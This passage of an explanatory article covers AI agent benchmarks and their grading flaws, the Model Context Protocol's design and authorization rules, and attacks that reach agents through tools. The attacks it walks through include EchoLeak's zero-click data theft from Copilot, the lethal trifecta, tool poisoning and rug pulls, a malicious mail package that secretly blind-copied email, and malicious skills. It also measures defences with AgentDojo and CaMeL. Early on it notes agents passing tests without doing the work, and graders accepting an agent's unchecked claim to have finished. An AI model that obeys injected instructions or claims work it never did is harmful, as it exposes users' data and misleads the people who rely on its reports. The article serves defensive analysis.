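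Vaghasiya and Bhat work for a company that offers a rival benchmark, and the audit used only one model on each test. The flight example is also puzzling, because the paper presents it as part of an audit of retail tasks. The audit's figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

Other researchers have found similar flaws, some of which let agents pass without doing the work. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, an agent that should have returned two orders handed the customer to a human and still passed, because the database was unchanged and the grading criteria didn't mention the return. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original gave credit for some empty and malformed replies. When its developers counted these as failures, the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B dropped substantially. Strong models' scores had been too low,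 because invalid tasks limited how well any model could do.

Sometimes an agent is marked as failing a task because the grader never ran. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the τ-bench airline results on the HAL leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below an agent written for the benchmark. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general agent often stopped without formally ending it. Only 51 percent of its conversations had been graded, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent, level with the other agent's. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but left the old numbers in place.

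Liu also regraded some older τ²-bench records with a newer version of the benchmark's software. For four telecom files, the software misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results. The benchmark's developers keep results from versions 1 and 2 separate because they aren't comparable.

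Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve this. It can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it can also accept an agent's claim to have finished the work without checking it. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, which uses such a grader, 23 times with the same model and settings, and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Part of that spread came from the agent behaving differently from run to run. Liu thinks leaderboards still work as rough guides, since none of the errors in the study changed which generation of models was stronger. But the top three on the banking tasks are less than a point apart, so there is little reason to trust their order.

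### Why long tasks fail

A task that needs many function calls can fail often even if each call is very reliable. Suppose a task needs 20 calls to succeed, and each has an independent 98 percent chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent.

| Success per call | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
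| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Real agents don't meet these conditions, partly because they can often repair a mistake, as the model did when it guessed the wrong column name in Willison's database. If an agent notices and fixes three out of four failed calls, the effective success rate goes from 98 to 99.5 percent, and the chance of finishing 20 calls rises to about 90 percent. Pi's rejected edits were repairable because the harness returned an error. Repair is much less likely after a valid call with the wrong city, since the weather service returns the forecast for Austin instead of an error.

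Failures also come in clusters. Ronacher saw no failures in fresh requests but a failure rate of about 20 percent in one user's session. If one session in ten had a 20 percent failure rate and the others had none, the average would still be 2 percent. About 90 percent of 20-call tasks would now finish without a failure, but almost none of those in the failing sessions would. The same 98 percent average success rate can therefore describe an agent that is slightly unreliable for everyone or one that is nearly useless for a few people.

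Clustering can also lower reliability. A wrong value from the third call is still in the conversation at the tenth, and the model may build later calls on it. After an undetected mistake, 98 percent is too optimistic for the calls that follow. Mario Zechner, who created Pi, makes a related point about code, which Willison quotes with approval. One person can add only so many mistakes to a project in a day, but agents can write thousands of lines in a few hours, and small errors pile up before anyone has read the code.

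An agent can't undo some mistakes even when it notices them. If it uses send_email to write to the wrong Anya, it can send an apology afterwards, but it can't take the message back.

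## The Model Context Protocol

Function calling gives a model a standard way to request a tool, but developers still have to write the code that connects each application to each service. With 10 applications and 50 services, that could mean 10 × 50 = 500 integrations. If they all follow one standard, each application and each service has to implement it only once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to be that standard.

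Nobody would have built all 500, so the actual saving is smaller than calculated. OpenAI's plugin format could have served the same purpose, but OpenAI has since adopted MCP for its apps in ChatGPT.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the AI application, including its harness, and a server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host runs a component called a client that handles the connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, as its example of a host. Visual Studio Code creates one client to connect to the server for Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, and another to connect to a server that reads files on the user's computer.

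The file server is local, so the host starts it as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Sentry's server is remote. It runs on Sentry's platform, communicates over HTTP like a website, and typically serves many clients at once. Besides tools, a server can offer resources (data such as file contents) and prompts (reusable templates).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and passes each server only what it needs. But the host also merges the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. Sentry's server can't open the user's files, but if the model reads a file and copies part of it into a call to Sentry, Sentry receives that part. A malicious server can exploit this.

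### Finding a tool and calling it

To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a request called tools/list. A server with a single search tool might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "find_article",
      "description": "Searches an encyclopedia.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"topic": {"type": "string"}},
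        "required": ["topic"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The messages use JSON-RPC, an older format in which every request has an identifier and the reply repeats it. The tool's definition is almost the same as the one for send_email, with the schema under "inputSchema" instead of "parameters". The last two fields mean that the client can reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and that different users can share the same copy.

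The host converts the definition into whatever format its model expects. If the user asks about otters, the model writes an ordinary function call to find_article, and the host hands it to the right client. Under the version of MCP dated 2026-07-28, the client then sends this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: encyclopedia.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_article
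MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_article",
    "arguments": {"topic": "otters"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "reading-app", "version": "2.3"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
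    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and returns the text it found, which the host adds to the conversation. MCP therefore operates between the harness and the tool, and the model needs no information about the protocol.

The headers, which are the lines above the JSON, repeat the method and the tool's name. A company's gateway, a program that screens traffic on its way to the server, can use them to limit or block calls to a particular tool without reading the JSON. Servers reject requests whose headers don't match the JSON, because otherwise a client could get a deletion past the gateway by labelling it as a search.

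### The same call before July 2026

Under the previous version, dated 2025-11-25, the client had to introduce itself before it could call anything:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Host: encyclopedia.example

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "reading-app", "version": "2.3"},
            "capabilities": {}, "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
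```

The server could answer with a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Host: encyclopedia.example
Mcp-Session-Id: 7d20e4b1-95ac

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_article", "arguments": {"topic": "otters"}}}
```

Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the protocol used to require an opening handshake but let the server decide whether to use a session. The new version removes both, and each request now carries the information that the client and server used to exchange at the start. A client can still send `server/discover` to ask what a server supports, but it doesn't have to.

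Sessions made large services harder to run. Such a service keeps many copies of its server, and a load balancer sends each request to whichever copy is free. Only the copy that created a session had a record of the client, so the operator had to keep routing the client back to that copy or give all the copies a shared data store. Without sessions, any copy can now answer any request.

Applications also disagreed on what a session was. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications started one at launch, and web applications typically started one per page load, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions. A shop's server that kept a shopping cart in the session would have lost the cart after each call from ChatGPT, while two unrelated conversations in a desktop application would have shared one cart.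 The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, says that instructions from one conversation could even influence another through a shared session.

Removing sessions also makes it safe to reuse tool lists. An agent may start subagents to do parts of its work. Because a server could show different tools in each session, every subagent had to fetch every list again. With 20 subagents and 10 servers, that takes 200 requests, compared with 10 if the subagents share the lists. However, a server can no longer reveal new tools after a particular call. A database server that used to show its query tool only after the model had connected must now list it from the start and return an error if the model calls it before connecting.

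### Passing a handle through the model

The shop still has to remember the cart. Alexander's solution is a tool called create_basket, which returns an identifier, or handle, such as bsk_a1b2c3. The model then copies the handle into its later calls:

```json
{"name": "add_item", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "shoes"}}
```

MCP has no special feature for handles. A handle is ordinary text that the server returns in a result and the model passes back as an argument. Servers for GitHub and Stripe already worked this way with pull requests and customers. Handles are more flexible than sessions because several subagents can fill one shopping basket while each controls its own web browser. The handle also stays in the transcript, so the model can find the basket again when the user reopens the conversation the next day.

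The model now has to copy the handle correctly, though, and the harness must keep it when summarising a long conversation. Alexander argues that models already carry file paths and commit hashes through conversations reliably, and that losing track of a cart's contents would be a problem with sessions too. If the handle is long and random, a miscopied one is very unlikely to match somebody else's cart.

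Handles also end up in chat logs and in the prompts of subagents, where other people may see them. Alexander therefore recommends that a server with user accounts check on every call whether the user may use the basket. A server without accounts can check only the handle, so it should make handles unguessable and let them expire. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, warns that a handle could otherwise become a "magic token with unlimited power". The protocol can't enforce these precautions, and Alexander's proposal offers them only as guidance.

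### Asking the user in mid-call

Some tools need an answer from the user before they can finish. The maintainers' example, from the Model Context Protocol's release candidate of May 2026, is a server that wants to ask "Delete 3 files?" Under the old version, it would have sent the question while keeping the original call open. Now it ends the call with a question instead of a result. In the format of the final version, its reply might look like this:

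```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete 3 files?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"delete": {"type": "boolean"}},
          "required": ["delete"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0="
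}
```

The host shows the question to the user. The client then sends the original call again under a new identifier, with the answer and an exact copy of requestState. Any copy of the server can complete the call, because requestState contains all the saved information it needs.

Anyone can decode the value above, which comes from the release candidate, to "step 1" and a list of three files named a, b and c. If the server checked the user's permissions only before asking, a tampered client could swap in the names of files the user isn't allowed to delete. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the returned value as if an attacker controlled it. If the value affects access or decisions, servers must protect it with a cryptographic code that reveals any change. They should also tie it to one user and one request and make it expire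 soon.

A reply doesn't prove that a person answered. The client may gather the information "from the user or other sources", and a host that always replied yes would produce the same message as a careful user. The server also decides whether to ask, and it can ask only if the client has declared support for such questions. Still, the feature is useful to honest developers. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

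### Authorization, version by version

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was calling, even though a server on the internet can receive calls from anyone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute the omission to MCP having begun as a way to connect programs on a single computer, where the host starts the server itself.

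In March 2025 MCP adopted OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account at a service without having their password. The client opens the user's browser at an authorization server, where the user signs in and approves the access. The browser then passes the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token that it attaches to every request. The client also generates a secret at the start and sends the server only a value derived from it. It must present the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

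The March version also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorization server it has never used before. No developer could register an application by hand with every server its users might choose.

The June 2025 version addressed two other problems. One was finding the right authorization server, which may belong to a different company from the MCP server. Clients had previously fallen back on default addresses, according to Descope, which sells login software. Now the MCP server publishes the authorization server's location. The other was that a malicious server could take the token a user had given it and try it on another server. The new version requires clients to name the server they want a token for, and requires servers to refuse tokens issued for a different one.

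One weakness of dynamic registration was that a program could register under any name. In November 2025, MCP's preferred method became one that uses a web address as the client's identifier. The authorization server reads the client's description at that address. This makes it harder to impersonate a known application, because the impostor doesn't control that application's address. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, though it still works for now.

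MCP also added issuer checks in July 2026. An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious one might try to trick it into sending a code issued by a legitimate one. Before opening the browser, the client must now record which authorization server it expects to respond. If the response names its issuer, the client must compare the two and stop if they differ. If the response names no issuer and the authorization server has not advertised that it includes one, the client continues. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

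The other July changes are smaller. A client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. Desktop programs must identify themselves as such, because some authorization servers had assumed they were websites and refused to send the user back to them. Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of this was new to OAuth, and that the changes mostly spell out how to apply OAuth when one client deals with many servers.

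### What MCP leaves to developers

All of these rules apply only if a server supports authorization, which the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. Zhou and colleagues overstate the requirement when they say OAuth has been mandatory since March 2025. A server that supports authorization must check that each token was meant for that server, and must not pass the token on to another service. Local servers shouldn't use the OAuth process, and instead take their credentials from the environment in which the host starts them.

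The protocol only recommends that a client ask for no more access than the task needs. Suppose a client has a token with the permission files:read and tries to delete the three files. The server should refuse and name the missing permission, files:write, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. But each service decides what its permissions cover, and it can offer a single permission that allows everything. Companies can also use an extension that lets an administrator approve a server once for all employees, who then never see a consent screen.

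Many servers have no protection. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. About 41 percent offered their tools to anyone, 30 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers they examined closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. They tested only servers that supported dynamic registration, and 96.6 percent had a flaw in that feature, so servers without it may have fewer flaws.

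*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In a sample of 179 addresses from two public registries, 94.6 percent of the servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth. The difference probably comes from the sampling, since an internet scan can find forgotten test servers that are less likely to be listed in a registry. Cloudflare's network hosted 85.5 percent of the reachable servers. Whether a server checks its callers may therefore depend more on the hosting company's defaults than on the standard.

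### Who decides what goes into MCP

Anthropic has since moved MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. In November 2025 the maintainers formalised how they run MCP, with working groups for particular subjects.

A change to MCP begins as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a text file submitted to a public code repository. Each proposal has an author, a sponsor and a status, which becomes "Final" if the maintainers adopt the proposal. The sponsor can also be the author, as with Alexander's proposal of 11 March 2026 to remove sessions. The maintainers fixed the contents of the new version on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to try it before publishing it on 28 July.

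Proposals that change the standard now also need a matching test in a shared test suite before they become final. Jones, a vice president of the foundation, argues that without such tests a standard can gradually become whatever the largest implementation does. That would defeat the purpose of moving MCP out of one company's control.

The July version broke existing software because it removed sessions and the opening exchange at once. In the same version, the maintainers promised to keep any feature for at least twelve months after deprecating it. Sampling, which let a server use the host's model, is among the first deprecated features covered by this promise. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that sampling had made it harder to work out which side was trusting which. New features can start as optional extensions, which work only when both sides support them. One of these, Tasks,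 lets a server return a reference to a slow job so that the client can check on it later.

The July version was still the current one in September, according to WorkOS (2026), another seller of login software.

### How widely people use it

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the Model Context Protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building clients and servers. That is four times as many as at the start of the year. The protocol's maintainers put the figure for the main SDKs close to half a billion. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems often download a library again each time they build or test a program, so one developer can account for thousands of downloads. A popular application can also serve millions of people from a single copy. The growth is better evidence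 of adoption than the total, but it may also partly reflect more frequent builds.

Counts of MCP servers also have limits. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers. Anthropic says millions of people use them every day, but doesn't break down usage by server. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 servers, but their count excludes all local servers and those inside company networks.

Figures from individual services are more informative, but they are rare. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries, and credits MCP for this.

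## Attacks that arrive through tools

MCP's authorization rules let a server check who is calling it, but they do little to protect the user from what the server sends back, or from the server itself. An attacker can put instructions in an email, web page or file that one of the agent's tools may later fetch. An attacker can also write a tool, or alter one that people already use. Either way, the attacker uses access that the user granted.

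### Why models follow instructions in data

Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types text into a website and the site's database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and every tool result reach it as one sequence of tokens.

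The harness can mark where a tool result begins and ends, and AI companies train their models to give the text inside less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them, which the right wording can overcome. No program can reliably check whether a sentence is an instruction that the user would want the model to follow, although a program can check whether a function call fits its schema.

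Often the user does want the agent to act on requests in an email. If Anya replies that she would rather meet on Saturday and asks for an invitation, the user may well expect the agent to send one. An agent that ignored all such requests would be safer but much less useful.

At first, people mostly thought of prompt injection as something users did to a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where a tool is likely to find it instead of talking to the model. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on that page could change what the chatbot did even if a person couldn't see it. The paper compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code.

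The researchers listed possible consequences, including stolen data, recommendations of scam websites, distorted summaries, and instructions that spread from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. Their demonstrations were qualitative, and some used applications they had built on GPT-4. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

When OpenAI released function calling in June 2023, it acknowledged a proof-of-concept exploit in which a tool's output made the model do things the user hadn't asked for. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm important actions. The first piece of advice is hard to apply to a mail tool, because a trustworthy mail tool can still return a message from a stranger. Confirmation is more useful, provided the harness recognises the harmful step as an action.

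### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had no such step. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs that answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which Aim Security named in its report.

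The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot would look for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. The email's text then caused the model to include confidential information in its answer, in a form that made the employee's program send that information to an outside server while displaying the answer. Nothing in the answer showed that the email had influenced it.

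Security researchers call this a zero-click attack. It still depended on the employee using Copilot and on Copilot retrieving the email, but both are part of normal work.

Copilot had the right permissions. It read the documents on behalf of an employee who was entitled to read them. The outsider had no account at the company, but could use the employee's by influencing the model. Copilot also couldn't send email by itself, so someone reviewing its tools might have concluded that it had no way to leak data. The data leaked when an answer was displayed, a step nobody would think to ask the user to confirm.

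To stop attacks of this kind, Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list restricting which sites Copilot's interface could load content from. EchoLeak got past all three because each blocked only some forms of what it was supposed to stop.

Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, which required no action from customers, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, so Reddy and Gujral seem to exaggerate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a production system. Their description of earlier attacks as largely theoretical also seems overstated, because Willison lists similar flaws that researchers had found since April 2023 in released products, including ChatGPT,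 Google Bard and Slack.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. This blocks attacks that arrive in those messages, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email needed to answer the employee's question.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim's announcement, Willison described the general pattern. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Copilot met all three conditions, and so did ChatGPT with the two plugins that Rehberger used in 2023 to steal private email.

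Thinking about it this way means nobody has to predict what the attacker will write. If the agent has no way to send data out, even a very persuasive injection can't steal anything. In practice, it is hard to remove any of the three. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and strangers' text, and if it can also send email, it has all three by itself. GitHub's official MCP server had the same problem in 2025. It could read issues that anyone could file on a public project, read the user's private code, and publish changes that other people could see. Even loading an image or showing the user a link to click can send data out.

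Companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, which works when one company controls the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine servers from different developers, and no single developer is responsible for the combination. Even within one product, the problem kept coming back. Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which hidden text on a web page could make Gemini gather passwords and code from the user's project and send them to a malicious site through a browser.

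Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect, say, 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Suppose an attacker sends 20 different injections and the filter has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and this may help the attacker, who can take a wording that worked once and reuse it against every other customer of the same filter.

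The trifecta covers only data theft, though. An agent that reads an attacker's text and has a tool for making payments could pay the attacker without revealing anything private.

### Poisoned tools

In all of these cases the tools worked as intended but returned hostile content. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts harmful instructions or code into the tool's own description or package. Because the model receives the descriptions before it calls anything, a poisoned description can affect how it uses other tools, even if it never calls the poisoned tool. The user may have seen only the tool's name, not its description.

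It is unclear how common tool poisoning is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a survey that catalogued 1,899 servers, scanned a random sample of 83 for MCP-specific problems, and found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of them. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, applies that percentage to all 1,899, though only the sample was scanned for tool poisoning. No whole number of servers out of 83 gives 5.5 percent, so a few may have dropped out of the scan. The estimate seems to rest on four or five servers, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that the developer meant harm.

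Users often install servers with few precautions. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) looked at 127 installation guides and found that 73 percent told readers to run code directly from GitHub without checking that it was intact. Another common danger is a package with almost the same name as a popular one, which a user can install by mistyping.

Checking a tool before approving it isn't enough, because the tool can change afterwards. An MCP server can send a harmless description when the user approves the tool and a different one a week later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends companies keep a registry of approved tool definitions and raise an alert when one changes. This catches a new description but misses a change to the tool's code that leaves the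 description the same.

### A mail tool that copied every message

Postmark is a service that applications use to send email, and its owners publish an official MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked properly and developers recommended the package to one another. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that made the tool send a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer.

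Suppose the user had installed this package to write to Anya. The model would call the tool with her address and the right message. The harness might show the draft to the user, who would see nothing wrong and approve it. The package's code would add the second recipient only after that. The tool would then report that the email had been sent, and the model would accurately tell the user so.

Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack didn't use it. The package's code never enters the model's context, and the confirmation step shows only what the model wrote. Authorization wouldn't have helped either, because the user had deliberately given the package access to the mail service. The user could have prevented the theft by staying on an older version or by reading the new code before installing it. Neither is possible with a remote server, because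 its operator can replace the code at any time.

Koi, which sells a product that screens packages, calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. To get that figure, Koi took the package's 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20 percent were in active use, counted those as 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the downloads were measured, and they don't show how many users there were. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working, including the line of code that stole email.

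### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a public registry where they can find skills for it. In early 2026, Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then in the registry and classified 341 of them, about 12 percent, as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. (The researcher, Oren Yomtov, did the audit together with his own OpenClaw agent, and the company's report is written in the agent's voice.)

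By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, of which Koi considered 824 malicious. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to just under 8 percent. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners. Bitdefender, another security company, had found malicious code in about 17 percent of the skills it analysed during the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The companies may have looked at different skills or used different criteria. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

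A skill consists largely of instructions that the user installs for the agent to follow, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from data would follow a malicious skill. Unit 42 adds that OpenClaw did not separate a skill's authority from the agent's. A skill could use the agent's files, shell and stored passwords, and could act through any account where the agent was signed in. A user who installed a skill for summarising videos was in effect trusting its unknown author with all of this access.

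### Measuring resistance to injection

Researchers often measure prompt injection with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates four settings in which an agent works with tools, and combines each user's request with each of the attacker's goals for that setting:

| Setting | User requests | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
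| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one combination, the user asks how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. The benchmark places the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, an ordinary program checks whether the code was sent and, separately, whether the user got the right answer. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the grader because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the grader.

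Both results matter, because an agent that refuses every task resists every attack but is useless. An agent can also resist an attack because it isn't able to carry it out. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and a likely reason is that the weaker ones often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as a normal request, to check whether it can do them. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations.

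The attack in the main 2024 experiments was a generic message saying that another task had to come first. When the message used the correct names of the user and the model, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7 percent of cases. The rate was 92 percent in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. It was zero for a goal that required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details, because the model often did only one. AI companies have since replaced all the models in that study, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers.

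AgentDojo tests only attacks that arrive in the data that tools return. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack on MCP systems, including malicious servers. Every server-side attack succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. Attacks that depended mainly on persuading the model succeeded less often, probably because companies increasingly train models to recognise and refuse them. That training doesn't help when the tool's own code does the damage, as in postmark-mcp.

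### Deciding what to do before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried several defences on GPT-4o. One was a separate model that checked every tool result for injections and stopped the agent if it found any. It reduced the attack success rate to about 8 percent, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. Repeating the user's request after every tool call also helped, although an attacker who knew this could tell the model to ignore the repetition. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

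The most effective defence in the study had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data. If the user asks for a summary of today's email, the model needs only the tool that reads email, and the harness withholds the others. An injected request to send a message then fails because the agent has no tool to send one. This defence lowered the attacks' success rate to 7.5 percent.

The defence worked so well partly because many of the user requests in AgentDojo only require reading data, while most attackers want to change something. In 17 percent of the combinations of user request and attack, the tools needed for the request were also sufficient for the attack. The defence also fails when the agent has to read some data before it can choose its tools. And if the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait for a task that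 comes with the tools the attack needs.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further and fixes the plan in advance. One model sees only the user's request and writes the complete plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns only values, such as an address or a date. Because the planning model never reads that content, an injection in it can't add a step to the plan. The software that runs the plan tracks where each value came from and can block a call on that basis, for example if it would send a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

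Malicious text can still corrupt a value, however. Debenedetti and colleagues had illustrated this weakness of isolated designs with a hotel listing that persuades the model to recommend that hotel every time. The agent carries out the plan correctly, but the user gets bad advice. A fixed plan also can't handle a request such as "do whatever Anya asks in her email", because the steps aren't known until the agent has read the email. Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction, but noted that approaches for application developers don't help people who combine tools themselves.

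### What isolation costs

For people with several MCP servers, Maloyan and Namiot measured a simpler form of isolation, in which the host restricts how data moves from one server to another. In their experiments, an attacker controlled one server and tried to misuse the others through it:

| Data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
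| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Complete isolation prevented most attacks, but the agent failed at about a third of the tasks it could otherwise have done. Many useful tasks need data to move between servers, such as reading a setting from a file and using it to query a database. Asking the user for approval prevents far fewer tasks, but the protection depends on people reading the question before they approve. Maloyan and Namiot also tried telling the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation, but 47.2 percent of attacks still succeeded.

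A proposed extension to MCP combines user approval with certificates and signed messages, so that a host can verify which server it is dealing with. This would make it harder to impersonate a well-known server. But a signature shows who sent a message, not whether the message is harmless. According to Koi, the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a respectable history on GitHub, so he might well have qualified for a certificate.

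Dhamsania misattributes Maloyan and Namiot's attack success rate of 78.3 percent to Unit 42, writing that Unit 42 connected five MCP servers to an agent and measured it, and links to another security company's blog as the source. Unit 42 has published its own research on attacks through MCP, which may explain the confusion.

The 78.3 percent success rate also applies only to cases where the attacker already controlled one of the five servers. With a single server, which the attacker controlled, the rate was 47.8 percent, and it rose to 58.4 percent with two and 67.1 percent with three. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all of them old by 2026. Some of the attacks in the study used sampling, a feature since deprecated in MCP.

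How likely a user is to install a malicious server is a separate question. If 5.5 percent of servers were poisoned and somebody picked five at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned server would be 1 − 0.945^5, or about 25 percent. Most people choose servers they have heard of, which probably lowers their risk, but the developers who installed the malicious postmark-mcp server also thought they were choosing one they had heard of.

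## The 2023 experiments in which models wrote their own tools

A user who doesn't want to install a stranger's tool could have the model write one instead. Three groups of researchers tried this in May 2023, although their concern was a shortage of tools and not security. Their argument has three premises:

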